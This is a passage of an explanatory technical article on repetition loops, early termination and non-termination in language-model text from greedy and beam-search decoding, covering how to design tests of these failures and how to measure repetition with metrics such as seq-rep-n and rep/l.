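# Repetition and early termination in text from likelihood-maximising decoding, and how to measure them

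## How language models write text, and how choosing the most probable text goes wrong

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible text. Separate software then turns those probabilities into words, a step called decoding. The obvious method is to find the text with the highest probability. This works fairly well for translation, but when the model writes stories or other long, open-ended text, the output often repeats itself, breaks off too soon or never ends. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), working with OpenAI's GPT-2 model, gave the broader problem its usual name, degeneration, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Text degenerates when decoding makes it repetitive, bland or incoherent, even though the model scores well on human text.

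### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), a vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. One entry, the end token, stands for no text and marks the text as complete when it appears.

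Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output, where $y_T$ is the end token. The model computes the probability of the whole output as a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. Suppose the prompt is "Is it raining?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, a full stop after it 0.5, and the end token after that 0.9. The complete answer "Yes." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, where the last factor is the probability of stopping, included in the product like that of any word.

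The model only has to compute the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. Since none of these is zero, every finite text, even nonsense, has some probability.

Without an end token, the probabilities of texts of different lengths could not add up to 1, as Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Locally Typical Sampling*. But an end token alone does not guarantee that they do. In their toy example, the vocabulary contains only the letter "a" and the end token, whose probability is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, and halves at each step after that. This process has a 58% chance of running forever. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete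 Decoding*, proved that when a network's internal values stay within bounds, as common design features ensure, the end token's probability never falls below a fixed value greater than zero. Text drawn at random from the model's own probabilities then eventually ends. Decoding can remove this guarantee, as the section on the three failures below explains.

The probabilities come from maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make a large body of human text as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the sum of $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ over all the tokens in that text. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

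Every prediction in this loss continues human-written text, never the model's own output. The target is the whole distribution of human continuations, and no term requires the single most probable text to be a good one. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a word that is the right continuation in 45% of contexts of some kind. A faithful system writes that word 45% of the time, so a system that writes it every time overuses it.

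### One step of each decoding method

In this simplified example, a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens continues the sentence "The soup was". Pure sampling, the simplest method, draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "hot".

Temperature sampling divides all the scores by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most probable tokens, and the method approaches greedy decoding as $\tau$ approaches zero. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

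Hewitt's Columbia University lecture notes, *Generation Algorithms*, group several further methods under the name truncation sampling. These methods discard the least probable tokens, rescale the probabilities of the rest and sample from them. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists min-p among the newer methods.

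| Next token after "The soup was" | hot | cold | good | salty | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.218 | 0.097 | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.261 | 0.174 | 0.130 | 0 |

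Sampling methods discard implausible tokens because there are tens of thousands of them and their small probabilities add up. If they together hold 3% of the probability at each step, to use Aboulalaâ's figure, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. Lowering the temperature alone makes such tokens rarer but never rules them out. Top-k does rule out tokens, but it keeps the same number, $k$, at every step. After "The capital of France is", almost any value of $k$ lets in nonsense, while after "The story begins with" the same value may exclude good openings. Top-p and min-p adapt the number of tokens they keep to the shape of the distribution. Many systems combine these methods, usually applying temperature first.

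Beam search works on several partial texts at once, so it does not fit in the table. At each step it extends every partial text it has kept with every possible token, computes the probability of each resulting text as a whole, and keeps the few most probable. The number it keeps is the beam width. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding.

### How greedy decoding misses the most probable text

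Greedy decoding and beam search are forms of likelihood-maximising decoding, which aims for the most probable text, but neither is guaranteed to find it. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from the company behind a widely used language-model library, gives a two-step example. After "The", the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The most probable next word is "woman" (0.4) after "The nice" and "has" (0.9) after "The dog".

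Greedy decoding chooses "nice" after "The" because its probability is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for "dog". It ends up with "The nice woman", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "The dog has" is more probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it discards "dog" at the first step. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both "The nice" and "The dog" after the first step, so it finds "The dog has".

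In a longer text, beam search can make the same kind of mistake later on, because a partial text that drops out of the beam never returns, even if its continuation would have been the best of all. A wider beam makes this less likely. Checking every possible text is generally infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens. For some models, there are exact search methods that avoid checking every text, but in everyday use people rely on approximate search.

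### Why the most probable text need not look typical

The mode is the single most probable text under a model for a given prompt. Even if a search could always find it, we would have a reason, unrelated to language, to doubt that it reads well.

Meister and colleagues use the classic illustration of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is likelier on every flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^-23, so in practice it will never occur. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable still, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

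In information theory, the information in an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely outcomes contain more information. Entropy is the average information over all outcomes. The coin's entropy is 0.97 bits per flip, which is about what a normal run of flips contains, but the sequence of 100 heads contains only 0.74 bits per flip.

Text that takes the expected word at every point resembles the 100 heads. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) hypothesise that people perceive text as human-like when the information in it is close to the entropy. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

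The coin analogy is limited because flips are independent and words are not. The theorem about typical sequences also rests on conditions that most neural language models do not meet, as the same paper acknowledges. More importantly, the analogy explains why random draws miss the mode, but it does not show that the mode is bad. If a model gives 90% of its probability to one translation of a short sentence, that translation is the mode and is probably right. The case against the mode in long text also needs Aboulalaâ's premise that a text predictable at every step gives the reader almost no information.

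The mode is also a poor guide to the model's other outputs. Suppose a model gives the empty answer a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among a thousand good answers. Each good answer then has just under 0.1%, so the mode is empty, yet 99 draws in 100 are good. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, warn that a short mode does not show that the model underestimates the average length. They put much of the blame for bad translations on searching for the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that a translation model's most probable output is often empty, and they blame the model. In the example above, both views are partly right. Giving the empty answer 1% is a small flaw in the model, but a search for the mode returns that answer on every run.

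### Open-ended and directed tasks

How much harm this does depends on the task. In directed generation, such as translation or summarisation, the input largely determines the output. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story from a one-line prompt, the input rules out some continuations but leaves a great many. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell count dialogue as open-ended in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, while Holtzman and colleagues place conversations with a practical goal somewhere in between.

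A directed task has fewer good outputs, so each can receive more of the probability, and the source text guides the choice of each word. The right length is also easier to predict. Beam search therefore remains a good fit for translation and speech recognition, according to Aboulalaâ, whereas developers of chat and creative-writing systems have largely abandoned it as of 2026. Greedy decoding is still common, partly because it takes little compute, running the model once per token as sampling does.

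### Three failures

Repetition is the failure that readers notice first. Asked for a story, a model might write: "The keeper climbed the stairs. He looked out at the sea. He looked out at the sea. He looked out at the sea." This is a loop, a stretch of text in which the same span of tokens repeats several times in a row. Some repetition is harmless, such as the refrain of a song or the city's name in an article about New York.

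Early termination means that the text ends before its content is complete. Suppose the source sentence means "The train leaves at nine, but only on weekdays", and the translation reads "The train leaves at nine." The translated words are fluent and correct, but they omit the weekday restriction, so a reader might turn up on a Saturday, when the train doesn't run. In the extreme case, the end token comes first and the output is empty.

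Non-termination occurs when a model fails to produce the end token within a limit far beyond normal length. For example, a user asks for a one-line birthday greeting, and the model writes one but keeps adding wishes, all different, until the software cuts it off at 20,000 tokens.

Greedy decoding can produce text that never ends, even when the model's probabilities look reasonable. Suppose the end token has a probability of 10% at every step and some other token always has a higher one. With pure sampling, the chance of generating 100 tokens without stopping is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Greedy decoding never stops, because it always picks the most probable token, which is never the end token. Welleck and colleagues proved that beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling can also fail to stop, since each can exclude the end token at every step.

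Repetition and non-termination can occur together or separately. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a "tight loop", in which a model repeats one short phrase word for word until it has used up its length budget. The birthday greeting shows non-termination without a loop, while the lighthouse story repeats itself but could end normally after its third look at the sea. Random sampling does not eliminate repetition. Truncation methods change how spread out the choice of tokens is, but *Don't Repeat Yourself* points out that they do not directly target the verbatim continuation of an earlier passage.

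### Why one overall score is not enough

The standard score for a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token on human text that the model did not train on. Lower is better. Perplexity cannot directly detect any of these failures, because it is calculated on human text and involves no decoding. Applying the same formula to the model's own output gives a misleading measure of quality, because a loop can consist of highly probable tokens and therefore have an excellent score.

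Quality scores for generated text, whether from human raters or software, reflect bad output but don't distinguish its causes. Two systems could each produce 90 good texts out of 100 and get the same average rating, even though one loops in its ten bad texts and the other stops after the first sentence. A penalty on repeated tokens might help the looping system but not the one that stops early, which may need a minimum length. That minimum length could make the looping system loop for longer. Because the average ratings are the same, they can't be used to choose between these remedies.

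## Setting up a test: prompts, decoding settings, length limit and human baseline

A tester can measure how often a model loops or stops early by generating many texts and counting the failures. The count depends on the prompts, decoding settings, length limit and number of texts, as well as on the model. It also needs a human baseline for comparison, because people repeat themselves too. A poor choice of any of these can hide a serious fault or make a rare one look common.

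### A model design from 2019

Holtzman and colleagues' test of GPT-2 is still worth copying, although the model is long out of date. They had GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, continue openings of 1 to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data. For each decoding method, they analysed 5,000 passages, each ending at the end token or after 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it finished with a phrase repeated at least three times, and they computed the same statistics on human text.

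| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

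The perplexities show how predictable each text is to GPT-2 Large itself. A perplexity of 12.38 means the model assigned the tokens of human text a geometric mean probability of about 8%. For greedy text, the mean is 67%.

Low perplexity on a model's own output does not indicate quality. Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row, and they conjectured that this is a property of language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious. Repetition loops push perplexity far below the human level. Suppose the first 40 tokens of a 200-token passage are as surprising as human text, and the other 160 repeat a phrase with a probability of 99% per token. The whole passage then has a perplexity of about 1.7, close to the figure for greedy decoding.

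The target is therefore the human value. Pure sampling overshoots it, with a perplexity of 22.73, because it lets in implausible tokens. But matching the human average does not prove that the texts are good. If half the passages were loops with a perplexity of 1.5 and the other half were nonsense with a perplexity of 102, the combined figure would be 12.4, almost exactly the human value. Checking the spread of perplexity across individual texts as well is safer.

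### Prompts

The openings in the 2019 experiment mostly called for ordinary prose, and a test of that kind can miss most of the loops in current models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 12 prompts for prose and 24 for structured output such as tables, logs, lists and JSON. For each prompt, they generated 15 texts of up to 3,000 tokens each, using the sampling settings that each model's developers recommend.

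| Texts containing a loop | Structured prompts | Prose prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75 of 360 (20.8%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 75 of 540 (13.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 of 360 (16.1%) | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 71 of 540 (13.1%) |

The overall loop rates are nearly equal and don't show that only Llama looped in prose. They also depend on the mix of prompts. Qwen's overall rate is slightly higher here because two thirds of the prompts were structured. With equal numbers of structured and prose prompts, the same loop rates for each kind would give Qwen 10.4% and Llama 11.7% overall, making Llama's rate the higher one.

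The choice of task mattered for older models too. Wiher and colleagues found that greedy decoding looped in 95.67% of stories from the small version of GPT-2, but in fewer than 1% of translations, summaries and dialogue replies. They used a different model for each task, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

A single prompt can determine the measured loop rate. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested Google's Gemma 4 models by asking them for long factual lists. With its reasoning mode off, the smallest model, E2B, looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations and in none of 56 attempts at seven other lists. Including the constellations prompt therefore raises the overall loop rate from zero to 11%.

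Some testers choose prompts that provoke loops. *LoopGuard* (2026) includes 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens, that ask the model to extract names from long, repetitive transcripts and return them in a strict format. Such prompts help compare remedies because they produce enough loops to count. Estimating how often ordinary users will encounter loops requires a random sample of real requests instead.

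A good test of a remedy also needs other kinds of prompts. *Don't Repeat Yourself* has nine families of prompts, including loop-prone dialogue, tasks where repetition is correct, and controls that should rarely loop. Results for each family can show whether a remedy stops loops or just suppresses all repetition.

Using the same prompts also lets researchers compare models. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would prevent degeneration. On another of Chen and Wang's prompt sets, Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6% of texts and the newer, larger Qwen3.6-35B in 4.5%.

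### Decoding settings and their order

In the 2019 results, changing only the decoding method moved one model's repetition rate from 0.22% to 73.66%. Reproducing a result requires the method's settings as well as its name. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling produced 0.36% repetitive passages in the 2019 results, but Wiher and colleagues found 15.87% with p = 0.85 in stories from the small GPT-2. The lower p may have contributed, because it discards more of the alternatives that could lead out of a loop, though the model and task also differed.

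The order in which the software applies truncation and temperature also matters. In the previous section's example, "The soup was", the model gave "hot" a probability of 0.40, "cold" 0.24 and "good" 0.16. Suppose we use top-p with p = 0.75 and a temperature of 0.5. If the software truncates first, all three words survive, and the temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If it applies the temperature first, "hot" and "cold" have a combined probability of 0.82, which is above p, so truncation removes "good".

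According to Chen and Wang, two widely used programs apply truncation and temperature in different orders. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, while Hugging Face's Transformers library applies the temperature first. With the same model, p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, this order can determine whether the model is able to leave a loop. If the token that would continue the loop has a probability of 0.85, llama.cpp keeps at least one other token, so the model can still leave the loop at that step. In Transformers, the temperature raises 0.85 to at least 0.92, and truncation then removes every alternative.

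Other settings can matter just as much. Many programs offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. On three loop-prone prompts, raising this penalty from 1.0 (off) to 1.15 increased the number of texts that Gemma 4's 26B model ended by itself from 14 to 29 out of 48. Reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, affected models differently. Switching it on increased the number of texts with loops from 1 to 13 out of 64 in the 31B model, but reduced it from 8 to 6 in the E4B model.

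A particular loop may not recur in different software, even with identical settings and random seeds. When the Gemma researchers regenerated eight looping texts from the 31B model in a second program, two no longer looped. Numerical precision also belongs on the list of settings, because *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that compressing a model's parameters to save memory tends to make repetition worse.

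A test of what users will experience should use the product's own settings, while a study of likelihood-maximising decoding must include greedy decoding or beam search. Chen and Wang generated their texts by sampling, so their loop rates are not directly comparable with the older figure of 73.66% for greedy decoding.

### Length limit

A longer text has more chances to enter a loop. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering one at each token and never gets out. About 2% of texts will be looping by token 200, and 26% by token 3,000. A test with a 200-token limit would therefore find a looping rate about one-thirteenth of that found with a 3,000-token limit.

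Loops can start late. When asked to list every episode of *The Wire*, Gemma 4's 26B model wrote 1,291 tokens in one attempt before it began to repeat an 11-token phrase. A test with a 1,000-token limit would have missed this loop.

Raising the length limit past some point reveals few additional loops. On three loop-prone prompts, the 31B model looped in 13 of 24 texts with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and in about as many at 8,000. A practical way to choose the limit is to double it on a small pilot sample until the loop rate stops rising.

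Differences in length can also distort a comparison between decoding methods. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search became less repetitive as the beam grew wider, but largely because its outputs ended earlier and so were shorter.

A text can reach the length limit without looping. On 24 structured tasks with known answers, Chen and Wang found a loop in only 1 of 360 texts from Qwen3-4B under default settings, yet about 24% were cut off mid-reasoning at the 3,000-token limit. Testers should record whether each text produced the end token or hit the limit. Otherwise they may mistake a long answer for non-termination, or a truncated answer for early termination.

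### Number of texts

The difference between top-p sampling and human text in the 2019 experiment, 0.36% against 0.28%, is less informative than it looks, because out of 5,000 passages it amounts to 18 texts against 14. Holtzman and colleagues do not state the size of the human sample, but 5,000 is plausible, since OpenAI released the data with validation and test sets of that size.

The gap is then only four texts, while chance typically produces a difference of about √(18 + 14), or nearly six. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.21% to 0.57% for top-p and 0.15% to 0.47% for human text. The two rates are therefore statistically indistinguishable in this experiment, and a smaller human sample would add to the uncertainty. If the true rates were 0.36% and 0.28%, a test would need nearly 80,000 texts from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the gap between greedy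 decoding and human text is far too large to be due to chance.

When a test finds no loops at all, the usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas, which rest on the central limit theorem, for samples smaller than a few hundred. A better bound comes from asking how high the true loop rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no loops in $n$ independent texts:

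$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For Qwen3-4B's 180 prose texts without a loop, the upper bound is about 1.7%. This assumes that the texts are independent, but they came from only 12 prompts. If all the texts from one prompt behaved alike, there would be just 12 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 22%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction called the design effect:

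$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of texts per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes for one prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. Gemma 4's E2B model looped in seven texts from one prompt and in none from the other seven prompts, so $\rho$ is about 0.86, the design effect is about 7, and the 64 texts are as informative as about nine independent ones.

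Treating texts from the same prompt as independent can change a conclusion. The Gemma researchers edited a few of the E4B model's parameters to reduce looping, and loops fell from 18 of 96 texts to 2, a drop of 16.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop is 8.3 to 25.0 points if the texts are treated as independent. Accounting for their coming from only six prompts widens it to between −2.1 and 49.0, which includes no improvement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, where standard errors that allow for related questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

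More prompts therefore help more than extra texts from the same prompts. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups (here, prompts) as the usual minimum for standard corrections of this kind to work well. A tester who can generate 600 texts will generally learn more about the overall loop rate from 600 prompts with one text each than from 40 prompts with 15 texts each. Repeated sampling is still useful for finding out whether a particular prompt leads to loops every time or only occasionally, but it adds nothing under greedy decoding, because the same prompt should produce the same text.

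### Human baseline

A repetition rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often human text repeats itself by the same measure. The best baseline is the text a person wrote after the same opening, cut to the same length as the model's output. If the model's texts stop at 200 tokens and the human texts run to 1,000, the human texts have more room for repetition, and the model will look less repetitive than it is.

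The human baseline also has to match the generated text in genre. *Don't Repeat Yourself* compares dialogue, stories and structured output with encyclopedia articles, using an overall similarity score from 0 to 1. The best method scored only 0.095. The paper attributes the low scores to the genre mismatch and uses them only to rank the methods.

For perplexity, the human baseline must also be computed with the same model that generated the text. Wiher and colleagues' human-written stories had a perplexity of 23.83 under the small GPT-2 and 19.28 under the medium one, so the 12.38 from the 2019 experiment would be the wrong baseline for either model.

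Structured tasks often have no natural human continuation, but a correct reference answer can serve as the baseline instead. If a user asks for the same sentence eight times, the correct answer repeats it eight times, and many rules for detecting loops will flag that as a failure. Running a rule on the reference answers before applying it to model output shows where it gives these false positives.

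### What a report must state

Someone else can repeat or judge a test only if its report gives:

- the exact model version, its numerical precision and the software that ran it;
- the prompts, how the testers chose them, and the results for each kind of prompt;
- every decoding setting, including penalties and reasoning mode, and the order in which the software applies them;
- the length limit, and how many texts reached it without an end token;
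- the exact rule for counting a text as a failure;
- the number of prompts, the number of texts per prompt, the raw counts of failures, and a confidence interval that allows for texts sharing a prompt;
- the source, size and length of the human baseline, with the same statistics computed on it.

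## Measuring how much of a text repeats itself

After generating the texts, a tester scores each one for how repetitive it is. Most papers count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Other measures compare neighbouring words or sentences, or check the model's predictions without generating any text. All of these give an amount of repetition, so a tester needs a further rule to decide whether a text is stuck in a loop.

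### Repeated n-grams

The most common measure is seq-rep-n, the share of n-grams in a text that duplicate another n-gram in it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, define it as:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

A text of $T$ tokens has $T - n + 1$ n-grams. The score is 0 if all the n-grams are different and approaches 1 as the text repeats itself more. Testers calculate the score for each text separately and then average the scores, so a phrase that occurs once in each of two texts does not count as repetition.

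The sentence "the cat sat on the mat ." has seven tokens, including the full stop. Two copies in a row have 14 tokens and 11 four-grams. The last four four-grams repeat the first four, which leaves 7 distinct ones, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36. Further copies add only repeats of these 7. Five copies have 32 four-grams and score 0.78, and ten copies have 67 and score 0.90.

| Measure | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
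|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq-rep-1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| seq-rep-2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| seq-rep-4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| seq-rep-8 | undefined | 0 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Duplicate sentences | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Consecutive word repetition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consecutive sentence repetition | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other formulas give the same text very different scores, so a repetition score is hard to interpret without its formula. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) multiplies the shares of distinct 2-, 3- and 4-grams and subtracts the product from 1, which gives two copies of the cat sentence a score of 0.80. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) also uses rep-r, the share of tokens that belong to any repeated pair of tokens. Rep-r counts the original as well as the copy, so two copies of the sentence score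 1.

Seq-rep-n does not depend on where the repeats occur, so a refrain that returns every few paragraphs can score the same as a short loop. It also rises only slightly when a model reuses a sentence with small changes. In Welleck and colleagues' examples, a text that keeps repeating the word "Portuguese" has a seq-rep-4 of 0.744, while a sports biography that lists the same honour again and again with a new date scores only 0.277.

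### How length, n and the tokeniser change the score

In the cat example, the score rises with length because the whole text is a loop. When a loop is only part of a text, the score falls as the surrounding text gets longer. Ten copies of the cat sentence contain 60 repeated four-grams. If nothing else repeats, seq-rep-4 is 0.30 when the copies are in a 200-token text and 0.03 when they are in a 2,000-token text.

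Ordinary prose also repeats more as it gets longer, since writers return to the same names and phrases. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) found that the raw number of repeats depends mostly on document length, and therefore compared generated stories with novels of similar length. Calculating the score in fixed-length windows also controls for length, and shows where the repetition begins.

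The value of n sets the length of the shortest repeat that counts. With n = 1, the cat sentence scores 0.14 on its own because "the" occurs twice. With n = 8, two copies of it score 0 because the longest repeated run is seven tokens. Figures for human stories in *NAREOR* (2021), a paper on retelling stories in a different order, correspond to a seq-rep-n of 0.308 for single words, 0.060 for pairs and 0.011 for triples. Small values of n therefore count a lot of normal grammar as repetition. Four is a common compromise because it ignores most pairs such as "of the" but still detects short repeated phrases.

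Scores for model-written text depend on n in the same way. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, scored 47.8% for n = 2 and 38.5% for n = 4 in tests by Li and colleagues. If one paper reported seq-rep-2 for this text and another reported seq-rep-4, their scores would differ by about nine percentage points even though the text was identical.

The score also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits "cat", "sat" and "mat" into a first letter and "at", the sentence has ten tokens instead of seven. Two copies then have a seq-rep-4 of 0.41 instead of 0.36, although the text is the same. The effect can be larger in real text. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) measured ten Japanese novels in their normal script, which mixes Chinese characters with phonetic signs, and again in phonetic signs only. The average seq-rep-2 rose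 from 0.60 to 0.78.

To compare models with different tokenisers, testers should convert all outputs back to plain text and split them in the same way, for example into words. Welleck and colleagues did this for GPT-2, whose tokeniser splits text into pieces of words.

### Repeats that follow each other directly

In a loop, the copies follow one another without a gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this directly. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, their formulas are:

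$$\text{consecutive word repetition} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{1}[y_t = y_{t-1}]$$

$$\text{consecutive sentence repetition} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i = s_{i-1}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The word measure detects "very very very" but gives 0 for any number of copies of the cat sentence, which never has the same word twice in a row. The sentence measure gives 1 for both two copies and ten, since every sentence after the first repeats the one before it. It measures how much of the text consists of immediate repeats, whatever the text's length.

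Xu and colleagues also define a version for phrases, which compares the last $k$ words at each position with the $k$ words before them. It detects a loop only if $k$ is a multiple of the loop's length. For ten copies of the cat sentence, it gives 1 with $k$ = 7 and 0 with $k$ = 6. A tester who doesn't know the loop's length has to try many values of $k$.

Consecutive sentence repetition is 0 when two sentences alternate (A B A B), but the share of duplicate sentences, calculated like seq-rep-n with whole sentences, detects the repetition. Both measures count only exact copies. According to Xu and colleagues, generated loops commonly contain a stray special token or a minor change between copies, and either breaks the match.

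Exact sentence copies are still strong evidence, because people rarely write them. In Xu and colleagues' test with greedy decoding, 44.2% of four-grams were duplicates, about 40 times the 1.1% in human text. For whole sentences, the share was 14.5%, more than a thousand times the 0.01% in human text. But a 100-word text may contain only four sentences, so its sentence-level score can take only a few values.

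### Repetition in the model's predictions

The measures rep/l and wrep/l involve no generated text. The model reads human text and predicts each next token from the human tokens before it. Rep/l is the share of top predictions that already occur among the last $\ell$ tokens:

$$\text{rep}/\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \in \{y_{t-\ell}, \dots, y_{t-1}\}\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the human token and $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's top prediction for that position. Replacing $\hat{y}_t$ with $y_t$ gives the human baseline. Wrep/l counts only repeated predictions that are wrong ($\hat{y}_t \neq y_t$).

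Suppose that after "the cat sat on the", the model predicts "cat" but the human text continues with "mat". With $\ell$ = 5, the prediction counts towards both rep/l and wrep/l. With $\ell$ = 2, the window contains only "on the", so the prediction counts towards neither.

Welleck and colleagues measured repetition over the previous 128 words and found a rep of 0.627 for their model and 0.487 for human text. The model's wrep was 0.352, and 39.5% of all its predictions were right. These figures imply that its predictions were right more often when they repeated a recent word (44%) than when they introduced a new one (32%).

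Even a perfect model could have a higher rep than human text, because always taking the top token overuses common words such as "the", which almost always appear in the last 128 words. The gap between 0.627 and 0.487 therefore reflects this effect as well as any faults in the model.

Rep/l requires no decoding, so it is useful for quickly comparing versions of one model, but it can't show whether generated text will loop. It also depends on the tokeniser. On the same articles, Welleck and colleagues' human baseline was 0.479 with whole words and 0.407 with GPT-2's tokens, perhaps because a window of the same length covers less text when it is counted in word pieces. Li and colleagues' rep-w has a similar name but is computed from the tokens of the generated text rather than from predictions on human text.

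### The 2019 baseline

Welleck and colleagues' main experiment is the usual reference point for seq-rep-4. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, which contains more than 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model the first 50 words of passages from articles outside its training data and had it continue each for 100 words.

| Source of the continuation | seq-rep-4 |
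|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.523 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.442 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 0.273 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.099 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.017 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.015 |
| Human | 0.006 |

A 100-word continuation has 97 four-grams. With greedy decoding, about 43 of them were repeats on average, compared with 0.6 in human text. GPT-2 was trained on far more text, but its greedy continuations still had a repetition score of 0.506 in a similar test. Like the preprint, the published paper, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (ICLR 2020), reports that 43% of n-grams were repeats with greedy decoding and 0.5% in human text, for a separate set of articles.

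Beam search produced more repetitive text than greedy decoding in this experiment, whereas Holtzman and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because every continuation here had the same length, so beam search could not score better by stopping early. The two tests also used different models and measured different things.

As with perplexity, test results should include the spread of scores as well as the mean. An average of 0.442 could come from texts that all repeat moderately, or from a mixture in which half are loops scoring near 0.9 and the other half hardly repeat.

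### Why the target is the human value

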